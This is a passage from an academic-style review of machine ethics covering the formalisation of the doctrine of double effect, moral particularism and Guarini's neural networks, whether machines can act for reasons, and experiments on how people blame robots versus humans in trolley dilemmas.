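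Risk is hard to add to a model. The obvious method, multiplying each death by its probability, counts a one-in-a-thousand risk to each of a thousand people the same as the certain death of one person, although the Catholic tradition treats the certainty of a harm as a separate consideration. The choice of utilities also matters. Kolker and colleagues note that if an injury has a utility of −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which does not match most people's intuitions.

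Their own planner, which is designed to avoid justified regret, handles risk differently. In one example, a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 percent chance of saving lives. If the research fails, the company has no reason for regret, because it knowingly accepted the risk. If it makes the beauty product, it can regret missing the chance to save lives. Judging a gamble this way is more plausible than judging it by its result, but nobody has yet combined this approach with a test for harmful means.

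Special duties are also missing. Suppose the railway pays Hank to keep trolleys off the side track, and the man there is relying on him. In HERA, a modeller could represent this duty by lowering the utility of the man's death from −1 to −6. The total would fall from 4 to −1, and Hank would no longer be permitted to throw the switch. But the man's death is no worse than before, and only Hank has the duty. A passing stranger may still be permitted to throw the switch, so the modeller would need different utilities for different agents.

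Both Wilson and Scheutz, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, do give some victims more weight, but they do so to predict people's judgments, not to say what an agent owes to whom. People also care about who caused the danger. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants in total. In some of them, participants judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who were to blame for the accident, whereas a program that counts lives would rescue the two.

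Finally, a count compares the harm of an act with its benefits, but not with the harm of other acts. The wish to avoid the choice, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left out of their original simulations, doesn't fill this gap. A direct rule would be easy to write:

```
impermissible(A) <- option(B), same_good(A,B), less_harm(B,A).
```

This would forbid Ian from shoving a man if he could shove a rock instead. But real alternatives rarely achieve exactly the same good. A bomber pilot might halve the civilian deaths by flying lower, at a slightly higher risk of being shot down. Walzer thinks soldiers should accept some risk of this kind, and a programmer applying his view would have to decide how much.

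### Can ethics be written down as rules?

Each of these repairs adds a rule, and somebody has to judge when the rule applies. Some philosophers think no set of rules could be complete.

Aristotle makes an early version of this argument in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He compares ethics to medicine and navigation, where people must consider what suits the occasion. Laws have to be general, he says, so they go wrong in unusual cases, and a fair-minded person corrects them. He likens this to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone.

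In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argues that however carefully someone wrote down a moral code, applying it mechanically would sometimes seem wrong to her. A kind person sees what a situation calls for rather than deducing it from a formula for kindness. McDowell argues that she can still act consistently, using Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of continuing a number series by adding two. Writing down the rule does not settle how to go on, because a person also has to understand how to apply it. McDowell concludes that if consistency does not come from a formula even in arithmetic, we should not demand one in ethics.

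Jonathan Dancy defends moral particularism, the view that moral judgment does not depend on general principles, by arguing that any feature can change its significance as a reason from case to case. Having borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it, but it may be no reason at all if I discover that you stole the book from a library. If Dancy is right, the fact that a harm serves as a means could count against one act and not against another. It seems not to count against a surgeon's amputation of a limb, for example.

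A logic programmer has a quick answer to the case of the stolen book:

```
reason_to_return(B) <- borrowed(B), not stolen(B).
```

The fact that reasons change with context does not by itself rule out principles, since a principle can include exceptions. But the programmer has to model all the exceptions, as Bonnemains and colleagues say of an earlier program that used this kind of logic. Dancy would say that the list of exceptions has no end. Nobody has proved this, and the best evidence for it is the record of principles that looked right until someone thought of a counterexample. Kamm and Quinn revised the doctrine of double effect, for example, and their revisions soon met counterexamples too.

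Olson tries to replace the list with a procedure. His logic formalizes Kant's test of whether an agent could still achieve her purpose by an act if everyone with that purpose did the same. For example, Karli wants to get travel money by making Jan a promise she will not keep. If everyone who needed travel money did this, Jan would not believe her, so the act is impermissible. The program needs no rule against false promises, but it does need information about how people would respond to them.

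It also needs a description of what Karli is doing. Olson's method replaces Jan with "some agent", since the test is not about Jan in particular. He leaves out the circumstances because including them would let people tailor their descriptions to get the verdicts they want. That is a sensible precaution, but Aristotle and Dancy think a moral judge has to consider the circumstances.

### Guarini's networks

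McDowell's argument is about codes that a person could state and follow, so it leaves open whether a machine could sort cases correctly without a stated code. Marcello Guarini tested this with small neural networks in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006).

Guarini trained a network on short descriptions of one person killing another or allowing another to die, with a motive or a consequence, such as killing in self-defence or for money. He labelled each example acceptable or unacceptable but gave the network no moral principles. The network then classified many new cases in the way he considered correct.

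This gives particularists some support, since the network had no explicit rule. But it may have learned a pattern that someone could write down as a rule. Guarini had also chosen the features that made up the cases, so he had already decided much of what was morally relevant. For example, a network that receives "kills in self-defence" as its input does not have to determine whether a killing was in self-defence.

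Guarini himself doubted that particularists could do without principles altogether. People classify cases, but they also change their minds, often after comparing two cases that differ in one respect. Someone who accepts the switch and rejects the push may look for the difference, find none that seems important, and revise one of the judgments. Guarini argued that such revision is hard to explain without at least some general claims about which features matter. His original classifier could not revise its judgments this way because it handled each case separately.

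### Acting for moral reasons

A machine might get every verdict right and still lack something that a moral agent has. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue this about autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They imagine a soldier who enlists in a just war because he hates the enemy's ethnic group and wants to kill its members. He obeys the laws of war and kills only people he is permitted to kill. Something still seems wrong with sending him, or with sending a sociopath who is indifferent to the people he kills.

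Purves and colleagues argue that a machine cannot act for the right reasons because it cannot act for reasons at all. On one common view, acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, which they think machines lack. On another, it requires taking a consideration to count in favour of the act, which they think machines cannot do either. They conclude that an autonomous weapon is morally objectionable even if it never makes a mistake.

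If they are right, no machine acting as the agent could fully satisfy the doctrine of double effect. HERA's version requires the agent to intend something good and to intend nothing bad. A machine without intentions would meet only the second requirement. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program can derive a formula that represents an agent's intention to save two people, but deriving the formula does not give the machine an intention.

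Both steps of the argument are open to doubt. Some philosophers think that a belief is whatever plays a certain role in guiding behaviour, and on that view a sufficiently complex machine could have beliefs. And if Thomson and Scanlon are right that an agent's reasons do not affect what it may do, the hateful soldier's killings are permissible, and the fault is in him. A machine without reasons would not have that fault. We could also treat the commander who deploys the machine as the agent, and apply the doctrine to the commander's intentions. This works well for a guided missile, but less well for a machine that selects targets its commander did not foresee.

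### Uses that do not require moral judgment

Even if a program cannot make moral judgments, it can help the people who do, for example by exposing assumptions. A committee could agree that harm must be proportionate without discussing how to combine several harms, but Bonnemains and colleagues had to choose a criterion for doing so before they could get a verdict.

A program can also check another system's plans. Bonnemains and colleagues suggest that when a machine shares control with a human operator, it could present the arguments for and against each option under several ethical principles, including ones the operator had not considered. A false alarm would waste some time, but the operator would still decide. If ethics cannot be codified, though, the checker will miss some wrong acts, and an operator who treats its approval as final will miss them too. Bonnemains and colleagues are sceptical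 of the stronger claim that a machine could be "more ethical" than a person, because it assumes that ethical considerations can be ranked on a single scale.

A third use is to test theories about human judgment. Wilson and Scheutz did this by comparing their double-effect model, and then its extension for empathy, with people's judgments. The results are evidence about people whether or not the computer understands the scenarios.

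### How people judge a robot at the switch

People may also want a machine to follow different rules from a person. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) tested this in two online experiments with 316 participants in total. In the story, a runaway train is about to kill four miners, and a repairman or a repair robot can switch it to a side rail, where it will kill one. As in Bystander, the death is a side effect, because the side rail itself slows the train.

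People expected the robot to sacrifice the one miner more than they expected the man to, and they blamed the robot more than the man for not doing so. They generally considered the sacrifice permissible for the man, yet blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing. According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, far fewer people called the sacrifice morally wrong when the robot made it than when the man did.

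Later experiments found that the difference depends on how the robot looks and how the story is worded. A year later, Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, added drawings of the agent to the story. In three studies, the first with 633 participants, people judged a mechanical-looking robot, but not a humanoid one, differently from a human. They also report that the difference can disappear if the story says that the agent will "direct the train toward the single miner" rather than switch it onto the side rail.

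Takanori Komatsu at first found no difference in how wrong people judged the choices of humans and robots. But two further experiments by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, reported in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found parallel patterns of blame in Japan and the United States.

In the largest follow-up, *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (2025), Malle and colleagues report 13 studies with more than 7,000 participants. People applied broadly similar norms to humans and robots, but consistently blamed humans less than robots for refusing to sacrifice one person. The researchers suggest this is because people sympathize with a human facing an impossible choice, though they call their evidence for this mixed. In *Editorial to the Special Issue on Morality and AI*, Bonnefon cites this paper and another on euthanasia, which together report over 20 studies, to illustrate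 how much work a satisfying theory of such judgments will take.

These results create a problem for a designer who wants a robot to follow the doctrine and meet public expectations. The doctrine permits Hank to leave the switch alone, but people would probably blame a robot more than Hank for doing so. Pereira and Saptawijaya's early program, which always selects the rescue in Bystander, would fit those expectations better. But people can be mistaken about whom to blame, so their expectations do not show that a robot has a stronger duty to intervene.

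Most of this research uses stories in which the death is a side effect. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* reports experiments by Yuyan Zhang and colleagues that also included the footbridge case. In the switch case, participants blamed an AI more than a human, whichever option it chose. In the footbridge case, they judged pushing more harshly than inaction, and it made no difference whether the agent was an AI or a human. So the kind of agent may affect people's judgments when a death is a side effect, but not when the agent uses someone's body.

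Blame also depends on the agent's role. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017) asked people about a drone strike that would stop a terrorist attack but endanger a child. According to the summary in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, people blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either. Malle and colleagues suggest that people less readily see a machine as part of a social structure, such as the chain of command that binds the pilot.
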